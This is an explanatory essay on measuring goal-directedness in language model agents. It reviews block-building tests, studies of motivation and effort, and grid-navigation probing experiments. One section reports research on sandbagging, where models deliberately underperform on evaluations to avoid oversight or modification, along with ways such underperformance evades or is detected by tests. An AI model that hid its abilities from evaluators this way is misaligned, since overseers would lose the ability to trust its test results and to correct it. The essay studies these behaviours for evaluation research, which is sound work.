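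Relaxing the assumptions widens the uncertainty. The strength of the system's preference between A and B is the difference between the success rates it expects from them. In the blood-pressure example, this difference could favour A by up to 0.4 or B by up to 0.8. If the system's beliefs are only approximately correct, to within 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the limits become 0.55 for A and 0.88 for B. The system may also have learned a stand-in for the intended goal. If the stand-in agrees with the intended goal in at least 90% of the cases with a good outcome, the limits are 0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two goals, both limits are 1, so the observations do not constrain the system's preference.

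Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who knows what an agent will do in every situation still can't infer what it wants or how competent it is. Bellot and colleagues show that even when an observer knows what an agent wants and that it is competent, they can't always predict what it will do next. The experimenter therefore has to test the mice with the riper cheese, because the 80% record with a weaker smell doesn't determine how either mouse will respond to a stronger one.

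## Comparing results with known abilities: the block-building tests

An experimenter could test a mouse's sense of smell separately, instead of offering it riper cheese, and calculate how often the mouse would find the cheese if it made full use of that sense. If it found the cheese less often than that, the cause would have to be something other than its sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent with language models and simulated building blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*.

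They define a model's goal-directedness as its propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, the property called extent above. They object that earlier measures, including MEG, largely follow task performance, which is arguably better evidence of ability than of goal-directedness.

### A ratio that allows for ability

The measure compares what an agent gained over random choice with what it could have gained:

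GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]).

E[R] is the agent's average return, E[R₀] is the average return from choosing at random, and E[R_c] is the best average return that any policy with the agent's level of ability, c, could achieve. An agent that makes full use of its ability scores 1, and one that does only as well as chance scores 0. A negative score means the agent does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged its ability.

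Suppose an agent has three blocks, 6, 8 and 9 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The possible towers are 14, 15 and 17 cm, so a random pair averages 15.33 cm. The agent has to measure the blocks with an unreliable instrument. Separate tests show that its estimates are good enough to pick the right pair nine times in ten, and that it picks the 6 and the 9 the other time. If it used this ability fully, its towers would average 16.8 cm. In the real task, it picks the right pair only six times in ten and averages 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15.33) / (16.8 − 15.33), or 0.59.

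A later version averages 16.32 cm. The table, with invented figures like those above, gives two ways this could have happened.

| | Expected from full use of ability | Actual average | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 16.8 cm | 16.20 cm | 0.59 |
| Later version, if ability grew | 17.0 cm | 16.32 cm | 0.59 |
| Later version, if ability stayed the same | 16.8 cm | 16.32 cm | 0.67 |

In the second row, the result improved but the extent did not. The towers alone don't distinguish the second row from the third, but the separate test of ability does. That test provides the independent measurement that Sohl-Dickstein's product of two factors needs. The score is also a matter of degree, unlike Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying, so it can detect an agent that applies half of its skill to everything. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the best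 towers its measurements allow.

The ratio is less useful for agents with very little ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses a "cheese-craving stone", which cannot move and so behaves the same way whether or not it wants cheese, and accepts that a method based on ability might handle such cases. But the stone's numerator and denominator are both zero, so its score is undefined. For an agent with slightly more ability, a small error in the ability estimate can change the score a lot. If the estimate is that its ability would raise the average tower from 15.33 to 15.5 cm, an actual average of 15.45 cm gives a score of 0.71. If the correct figure for its ability is 15.6 cm, the score is 0.44.

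### Four tasks and their parts

Everitt and colleagues use three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model reads a description of the situation, can reason in writing, and gives one action at a time, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each measurement is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true height, with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. For a 9 cm block, a single reading is typically out by about 0.9 cm, the average of four readings by 0.45 cm and the average of nine by 0.3 cm. According to the model's instructions, readings are noisy, repeating them helps and there is no limit on their number.

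| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, state how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
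| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers action by action | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | The same again, with unknown heights | All five |

Dividing the blocks is an NP-complete problem, so no one knows a method that stays fast as the number of blocks grows. With so few blocks, a model can check every arrangement, since there are 3 for three blocks, 7 for four and 15 for five. With blocks of 6, 8 and 9 cm, the best answer is to leave the 9 cm block on its own and stack the other two. The environment makes building harder by replacing about one action in five with a random one and adding an irrelevant Wikipedia extract to about one reply in five.

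To estimate what a model's abilities would allow, Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. In Information Gathering, each simulation uses the true block heights from one of the real runs. It adds to each height a randomly drawn error that the model made in the separate height test, then stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. For example, if it draws errors of +1.3, −1.0 and +0.2 cm for blocks of 6, 8 and 9 cm, the estimates are 7.3, 7.0 and 9.2 cm, so it stacks the 6 and 9 cm blocks and records their true combined height, 15 cm.

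The simulations for the other tasks have more steps. They draw the number of arrangements the model managed to list, generate that many at random, add an evaluation error to each, and pick the one that appears best. They then move blocks to the wrong tower as often as the model did when selecting or building.

A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum critique of the study (GDM is Google DeepMind, where four of the study's seven authors work), questions how Information Gathering can have a score when it has only one subtask. The simulation applies height estimation once per block and treats everything else as perfect. Any slip in comparing the estimates or stacking the blocks therefore lowers the goal-directedness score, even if it comes from a lack of skill. This probably matters little for two blocks.

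### What eight models did

The study covered three of Google's Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three of OpenAI's GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks, in March and April 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore describe non-thinking models available in early 2025, which are several generations behind current ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the block tests on newer models.

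No model made full use of its abilities on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although several did on Cognitive Effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. *GDM paper* puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and objects that such high scores leave almost no room to show whether a later model is more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues stress instead that most models fell short on tasks with at most five blocks. Both readings fit the scores, but the lack of room for higher scores is a serious drawback when comparing successive versions of a system.

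The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights to build something than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. The readings were too noisy for the difference between 10.17 and 10.29 to show which block was taller. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but added "for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers.

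Fewer readings can also be sensible. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, saw that two were probably tallest, and measured only those two three more times each. It built the best possible tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that measuring less would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks well, but most did not. Taking fewer readings does not in itself lower the ratio, which depends on the towers built.

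The Plan and Execute task produced the paper's best evidence that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model solved the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness because they built as well within the whole task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect builders in the separate test but did no better than the other models in the whole task. An evaluator who looked only at the final towers would have missed this difference.

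One published transcript of that task shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. The agent correctly decided to leave the tallest of three blocks alone and stack the other two. The environment then swapped one of its actions, and after correcting this, the agent stacked the tallest block on one of the others. A later reply contained a Wikipedia extract about language models, and the agent praised the explanation and declared its task complete. Its shorter tower was 5.1 cm high when it could have been 8.9 cm. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, this failure counts as a lack of ability to the extent that the same model makes such slips in the separate building test, which includes the same disturbances. Otherwise it counts as a lack of goal-directedness.

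Models may also do poorly on the larger tasks because their performance drops as the text they have to read gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led models through the subtasks one at a time without clearing the earlier text, and then had them build. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the same work themselves, so the length of the text doesn't fully explain the poor results. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, doing worse with long texts in some settings. The test covered only the Gemini models, on Information Gathering and the Combined task, so it leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which showed the study's most striking gap between building alone and building within a task.

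### Signs of a stable trait

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. If so, researchers could measure it on tasks that divide neatly into parts and expect the result to carry over to tasks that don't. However, the four tasks share many of their parts, so some agreement was likely anyway.

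Two further checks resemble tests that psychologists use on people. In a progress ratio task, participants must do more and more work for the same reward, and the experimenter records when they stop. Estimating a block's height is similar because each extra reading improves the estimate less than the one before. Ranking the models by their median number of readings gave almost the same order as the main measure, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the exception. The mean matched the main measure much less clearly, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which made them look very persistent.

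In the other check, the model has to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a certain height, and the model can then give up or start again. Willingness to rebuild matched the main measure for five of the eight models, which come from two companies, but not for the three Gemini models. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

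### Whether the ability tests get full effort

The method depends on the separate tests showing what a model can do. If the model doesn't use its full ability on those tests either, its measured ability will be too low, which makes the denominator too small and the score too high.

Everitt and colleagues treat the number of readings in the height test as a sign of goal-directedness and the final error as a measure of ability. But readings are unlimited, so any model that can average numbers can get arbitrarily close to the true height by taking more of them. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings of a block, 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm, and submitted their average, 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm. The typical error for such a block is about 0.55 cm with three readings and 0.09 cm with a hundred, so this measure of ability depends largely on how many readings the model takes.

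Suppose one agent measures each block once in both the height test and the tower task. Its typical error is the same in both, so it scores about 1. A second agent measures each block nine times in the height test and four times in the tower task. Its typical error for a 9 cm block rises from 0.3 to 0.45 cm, so it scores below 1, even though it takes more measurements than the first agent in both settings and usually builds better towers.

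Everitt and colleagues say their method relies on the assumption that a small subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task. They find this intuitively plausible and argue that their results support it, because otherwise the models would have scored as fully goal-directed or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall. They also acknowledge that the opposite could be true, since a larger task might motivate a model more or give it time to notice its mistakes, and they say they revised their instructions to limit this risk. Their argument supports the claim that models use a larger share of their ability in the small tests, but it doesn't show that they use all of it. A score of 0.95 is therefore best read as a comparison between two levels of effort, and as an upper limit on the share of its full ability that the model used in the long task.

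Later evidence suggests that ordinary instructions leave some ability unused. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each model did every kind of task with and without a passage urging it to perform well, and a panel of language models compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The urging improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the panel preferred the urged version 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. Some of this may be style, since urged essays were 17 words longer on average and urged failure reports 66 words longer, and the panel tended to favour longer texts. But the translations also became more fluent, and the essays' arguments went deeper. A test without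 such encouragement therefore probably understates ability.

### Combining skills as a skill of its own

A model that can measure, plan and build might still not know how to combine these abilities. The simulations don't account for this, so the shortfall would be counted as low goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues recognise this risk. They inspected the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring first and then considering how to stack. In the three tasks that involve dividing the blocks, the researchers had to add a hint that a first guess might not be the best arrangement.

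A model that can do each step of a task may still fail at the whole task. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. A typical question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical tools. The model has to pick out the electrical items, then add 1, 3 and 1. Overall, 16 representative models got both steps right separately for about 80% of questions, but got only 51% of the full questions right. People without special training did about as well on the full questions as on the separate steps.

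Everitt and colleagues' ratio can be applied to these results by taking the share of questions with both steps right as the expected result and treating chance success as zero. Llama 3.3 70B then scores 73.3/90.0, or 0.81, SimpleRL 8B scores 25.0/56.7, or 0.44, and humans score 1.05. This would mean that SimpleRL 8B uses less than half of its ability, but reluctance is an unlikely explanation for failing to add three small numbers. Alazraki and colleagues instead propose that the models lack a skill. Questions that mix the two kinds of reasoning appear to be rare in training data, and in the two models whose internal activity they examined, the full question mostly activated the parts involved in arithmetic and hardly any of those involved in common sense. Adding irrelevant text to the common-sense step lowered scores only moderately, so length was not the main cause here either.

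Combining skills does not always lower performance much. Alazraki and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point on an older benchmark in which both steps are arithmetic. The block tasks, however, mix measuring, planning and building. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that worked examples of the simple tasks could even make models worse at the composite task, because the models struggled to recognise which skill to use at each step.

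If the ability to combine steps grows between versions, the ratio will show a gain in goal-directedness. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) compared pairs of models from the same developer and generation on problems whose individual steps the model could already solve. GPT-4o failed to combine the steps in 49% of cases, and o4-mini, which reasons before answering, failed in 18%. For DeepSeek's models, the figure fell from 41% to 31%. If the success rate were treated as the extent of goal-directedness, the OpenAI models' score would rise from about 0.51 to 0.82. That rise could reflect greater skill or longer work on each problem, since the reasoning models had up to 2,000 extra tokens. The study doesn't establish the cause.

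This objection is weaker for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took only one reading of each block. The model had correctly written that the next step was to measure each block again, and it had the skills to do so. Low goal-directedness is a more natural explanation for its single readings than for GPT-4's trouble with building as part of a larger task.

### Competing goals and encouragement

A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking twenty readings of every block. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare such models with people and animals, who always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy. Their measure covers only the goal in the instructions, but they argue that knowing how far a model pursues that goal is still useful.

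The reply is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from a change in the score. If a developer relaxes the training for brevity, the next version will measure more and score higher, with the same skills and perhaps no stronger commitment to tall towers. Someone who redefined the task as building a good tower quickly might find that both versions were fully goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a general form of this problem, since an observer can rarely tell from behaviour exactly how to specify a goal.

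Encouragement should help if the shortfall comes from motivation. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in bothering. They report results only for the Information Gathering task, where the first message improved the towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained "far from" what full use of its abilities would give. This is a little hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score in the main results.

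In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such messages on five models. Telling a model that its work was meaningless or futile reliably reduced its effort, performance and answer length. Messages meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped some models but not others. Zhou and Ackerman's urging had a more consistent effect, perhaps because it asked for quality directly. When they offered rewards instead, the model's work was no better for outcomes it had consistently chosen over others than for outcomes it ranked low. A model may therefore respond to an instruction to try harder without responding to reasons for doing so.

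Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. When the models broke their answers down, ratings of interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor, and ratings of mastery and lack of fear formed an "able" factor. These factors resemble goal pursuit and ability, but they may not separate the two. They had a correlation of 0.66, and a commenter in the forum discussion *do llms have desires* suggests that a model's report of how much it likes a task may itself be a prediction of how well it will do. Reported motivation correlated with judged performance at 0.33 to 0.41, which would be expected whether the reports reflect motivation or predicted performance.

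There is also no obvious way to measure effort directly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) counted the tokens in a model's answer and reasoning to test whether models avoid tedious work, but warns that exertion may be more complex than token count. In the block tasks, the number of readings is a better indicator because each reading has a known value to the task.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines *sandbagging* as intentional underperformance during evaluation or training that obscures what a model can do, often to avoid further oversight or intervention. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability. A low test score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the model was trying.

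Deliberate underperformance affects Everitt and colleagues' ratio differently depending on where it occurs. Suppose a model can average 16.8 cm with the three blocks from the first example, but can also deliberately lower its result to 16.2 cm.

| Where the model holds back | Measured ability | Actual average | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm | 1.00 |
| Only in the full task | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.59 |
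| Only in the separate tests | 16.2 cm | 16.8 cm | 1.69 |
| Everywhere | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.00 |

If a model holds back on some tests but not others, this can show up in its score. *GDM paper* suggests treating an unexpectedly low score as a warning sign, and a score well above 1 should be just as suspicious. But a model that holds back equally on every test gets the same perfect score as an honest one, so an evaluator would conclude that it was doing its best with modest abilities. This mistake is possible because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) explains, sandbagging means underperforming relative to an ability that the evaluator may not know.

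That study avoids the problem by testing for a tendency to sandbag rather than for a particular instance of it. It gives a model a harmless test, described as a stand-in for a test of dangerous abilities. The instructions say that a high score would lead the developer to modify the model, which could then no longer help its users, and that the model should therefore covertly underperform. A model that complies has shown that it is willing to sandbag, whether or not it has done so elsewhere.

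Instructions like these make the results harder to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without this warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. This shows that a model can lower its score when it has a reason to, but the experimenters supplied both the goal and the reason. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that such experiments leave unclear whether the model is acting on a preference of its own or following instructions.

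Slama and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, therefore tested whether a model's preferences affect what it does when nobody has told it to act on them, which is a precondition of sandbagging. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences showed in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The study didn't measure sandbagging itself.

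Zhou and Ackerman told models that winning a writing competition would lead a sponsor to fund something harmful, then excluded outright refusals. Although nobody had told the models to write badly, the panel preferred their work over work with no such consequence only 40.5% of the time, and only 29.9% of the time for grant abstracts. The most likely cause is training against helping with harmful projects, and it isn't clear that the models were concealing anything. Either way, evaluators can underestimate a model's ability if they measure it on a task that looks harmful.

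Sometimes the developer causes the underperformance. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses Claude Fable, a later Anthropic model. In a document published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic stated that Fable's performance would silently get worse if a separate classifier detected someone using it to develop advanced language models. Anyone who tested Fable on such work would underestimate the underlying model, for reasons unrelated to its skill or its pursuit of goals.

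Several proposals for detecting sandbagging rely on incompetence being hard to fake consistently. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) recommends looking for sudden improvements when the context changes or when the model believes nobody is testing it. It also suggests disturbing the model with increasing noise. A model of limited ability should get steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the model's ability. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a sandbagging agent to construct a statistical test that separates sandbagging from incompetence, intended for evaluators who can observe only behaviour.

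The block tasks have an advantage here because anyone can calculate the best possible tower and see how far a model fell short. The essay *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* argues that hidden ability is harder to draw out when people can't verify the results, because they can train a model only to produce work that looks good to them. If they can verify the results, they can reward real success and at least tell whether the training worked. A developer who suspected a model of measuring blocks badly on purpose could train it briefly on accurate measurement and test it again. A sudden improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, though a model that had only learned to take more readings would improve just as fast.

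## Looking for goals inside the model: a grid-navigation study

If an agent in a maze turns left where the shortest route goes right, it may be wrong about where the exit is, it may know where the exit is but have planned the route badly, or it may not be trying very hard to get out. The block tests measure how far an agent falls short of its abilities, but not what it believed when it made a particular bad move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for those beliefs in the model's internal activity. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, so researchers can record its internal activity as it runs.

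### Optimal moves and useless keys

Each grid is a square of text symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal, with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on each side. At every step the model sees the whole grid, reasons in writing and moves one cell up, down, left or right. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding part of the grid, but even GPT-5.1-Thinking kept backtracking and heading for known dead ends. They dropped this version because it was hard to tell weak pursuit of the goal from lack of ability.

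The researchers used six obstacle densities, from open space to a maze with no circular paths. For each combination of size and density, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest paths, so they could mark every move as optimal or not. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no obstacles to 66.6% in the full mazes. An agent with a fixed goal and limited ability would produce this pattern, but so would one that puts less effort into hard grids.

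Next, Arghal and colleagues reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which keep the difficulty the same. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But the test could miss a habit of drifting right if goals lay to the right about as often as to the left. The habit would then help on half of the grids and hurt on the other half, both before and after mirroring, leaving the averages equal. The test also can't detect half-hearted effort, which would be the same in every orientation.

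The tests with keys are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, it succeeded in all 100 runs, so it can take a detour to reach a later goal. The researchers then removed the door, which left the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. However, only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and in open space roughly half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given cell, so the key influenced the agent less than the 75% suggests.

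In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected from a random choice of route. Favoring the route with the key doesn't lengthen the path, so it is compatible with full pursuit of the goal, although the success rate was slightly lower than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

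All three explanations of a bad move could apply to the useless key. The instructions explain that keys open doors, so the agent may have believed it needed one. It may have planned carelessly. Or it may have had a competing tendency to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect something close to this last explanation, since keys usually mean progress in the games a model reads about in training.

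### Reading a map out of the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called *activations*. GPT-OSS-20B uses 2,880 of them per token at each layer. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to predict some fact, such as the agent's position, from these numbers. Researchers run the model on many grids, record its activations, and train the probe on examples where they know the agent's position. If the probe then predicts the position correctly for grids it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about that position.

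Arghal and colleagues used their main probe to predict what was in a cell from the cell's coordinates and the activations from the last three tokens before the model started to reason. They repeated this for every cell to map what the model seemed to represent, and they call the result a cognitive map.

On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% of the cells correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7%. Depending on grid size, the network recognised 83% to 99% of goal cells and 72% to 100% of agent cells, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. Its single best guess for either position was less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls.

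They also looked for plans by training another decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. Before the agent reasoned, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time and the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, because routes often run straight for several cells and a guesser who knew only this would also beat it. But a larger decoder did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoders were reading a plan rather than solving the maze themselves.

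Reasoning changed what the probes could find.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cells identified correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Next move predicted correctly | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Average error in distance to goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout towards the next move. Consistent with this, predictions of five or more moves got worse after reasoning. But the drop in map accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost information about the grid, because a probe can miss information that the model has. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder still gets a third of those moves wrong.

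### Mistaken belief or poor pursuit

Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, but the decoded map puts the goal to the agent's right. If the agent moves right, it makes a mistake on the true map but the best move on the decoded one, so it seems to be pursuing its goal properly with a wrong idea of where the goal is. If it moves left, the move is wrong on both maps, and the likely causes are a bad plan, weak pursuit or a probe error.

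Arghal and colleagues applied this test to every move and found that 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. Among the moves that were wrong on the true map, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, though this share varied a lot with the number of obstacles. They therefore attribute a substantial part of the agent's failures to faulty representations. The last two columns of the table show each kind of error as a share of all moves. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the study's averages.

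| Obstacle density | Wrong on the true map | Wrong, but optimal on the decoded map | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 1.0 | 33.4% | 12.5% | 20.9% |

The errors in the first column increase with obstacle density, but not necessarily because the agent pursues its goal less well. At low densities, mistaken beliefs explain nearly all of the errors. In the full mazes, most errors remain unexplained, but weak pursuit isn't clearly the cause. Walls make routes harder to plan, and the probe is also least accurate at detecting them. The method excludes errors explained by mistaken beliefs but doesn't separate bad planning from weak pursuit.

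A more basic difficulty is that the agent's moves fit the true map better than the decoded one in almost every condition. On 11-cell grids, for example, 84.1% fit the true map and 77.3% fit the decoded one. If the decoded map captured the agent's beliefs, its moves should fit that map better. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the true map, depending on the grid's size. The agent evidently had information that the probe missed.

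Arghal and colleagues explain this by noting that a single best guess for each position discards the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. Part of this improvement may be automatic, because with ten candidates almost any direction is likely to be best for one of them. Some careless moves will match even a single decoded map by luck, so not all of the 57.9% can be evidence of mistaken belief.

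### Information the model may not use

The prompt contains the whole grid, so any model that reads it will probably encode some information about the goal's position. A probe that recovers this position shows that the model has encoded it, but not that the model uses it to choose moves, let alone that it is trying to reach the goal. The poor decoding of walls slightly strengthens the case that the model does use it, since it suggests that the model represents the agent and the goal better than the rest of the grid.

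To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *activation patching*, they record the model's activations on one grid and insert them while it processes another. Arghal and colleagues paired grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and that called for different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even at the places where their probes had worked. Patching all layers at once did change the move, but doing so at the tokens that describe the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid to read. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers, and they leave the causal link between the decoded maps and the agent's behaviour as an open problem.

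An overlapping team used the same model to study what comes between belief and action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, analysed 3,194 decisions on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation with probes, and inferred how much it valued each situation from its choices, using inverse reinforcement learning. They then calculated

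belief-action gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move),

where both expectations use the decoded beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that up is worth 1 and right is worth 0, and a 30% chance of the reverse. Up has an expected value of 0.7 and right has 0.3. If the agent moves right, the gap is 0.4, whatever the truth turns out to be. A mistaken belief doesn't add to the gap, because the calculation takes the agent's beliefs as given.

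When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to act without reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning, it was 0.268, although the decoded beliefs had become less certain. The model therefore seemed to act more in line with its beliefs, even though it was no surer about the grid. This may be a gain in the pursuit of a goal, but it may equally be a gain in ability, because reasoning also gives a model the chance to plan. The estimates are also rough. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Each stage also had its own value model, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

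Other results are easier to interpret. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway. Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 161 instances the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six of its reports about the current situation stayed correct. A false belief about the situation is unlikely to explain those 66 switches.

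Okcu and colleagues found the same contrast between reading and controlling that Arghal and colleagues had found. A probe could predict fairly well from the activations during reasoning how settled the model was on a move. Yet pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Adding one sentence to the written reasoning, stating that the second-choice move was correct, changed the model's choice in at least 62.5% of cases, even when the model had been nearly certain. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits to the activations don't prove that the model ignores the information in them, since other edits might work.

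### Behaviour or structure

These studies assume that looking inside a model can reveal something about its goals that behaviour can't. Adam Shimi argues in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that what people care about when they discuss goal-directedness is a range of behaviours, such as acquiring resources or resisting correction. He earlier defended a strict version of this view, in which two systems that behave alike in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, whatever is inside them.

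*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a case that tests this view. One noughts-and-crosses player works out the best move from the rules, and another looks it up in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems to be pursuing a win. Shimi's strict view treats them as equally goal-directed if they behave alike in every situation. On a larger board, the first player could still work out a move but the second would have no entry to look up, so their complete behaviour would differ.

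Richard Ngo, whose comments Shimi credits, objected that for a generally intelligent system the table would have to be infinite. Two such systems that were finite could hardly behave the same in every situation unless they did much the same thinking, so in his view the imaginary table shouldn't shape the concept. His example was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that searches through possible games but has a component that also plays well without searching. An observer might struggle to tell the two apart from their moves, but knowing which one searches helps predict how each will handle an unfamiliar position.

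Shimi's best reply is that this makes internal structure good evidence about behaviour, and he agrees that researchers will probably need it, because nobody can observe a system in every situation. Both sides would therefore look inside the system in practice, but their disagreement still matters for comparing versions of a system. Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that loves cheese but makes mistakes behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and is terrible at avoiding it. On the strict behavioural view, the two mice do not differ. But if someone improved the skills of both, the cheese-lover would find the cheese more often and the cheese-hater less often. Even a complete record of what a system does now doesn't cover what it will do once its developers make it more capable.

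### Goals without clean boundaries

A goal is easier to find inside a model if it is stored separately from the model's knowledge and skills. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a "clean" form of goal-directedness, in which one slot holds the system's goal and a separate engine (knowledge, reasoning, skills) pursues whatever is in the slot. In the "messy" form, a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb produces the behaviour, and there is no sharp line between goals, beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. For example, someone who walks past a jar of cookies may take one on impulse, without having wanted it beforehand or decided to take it.

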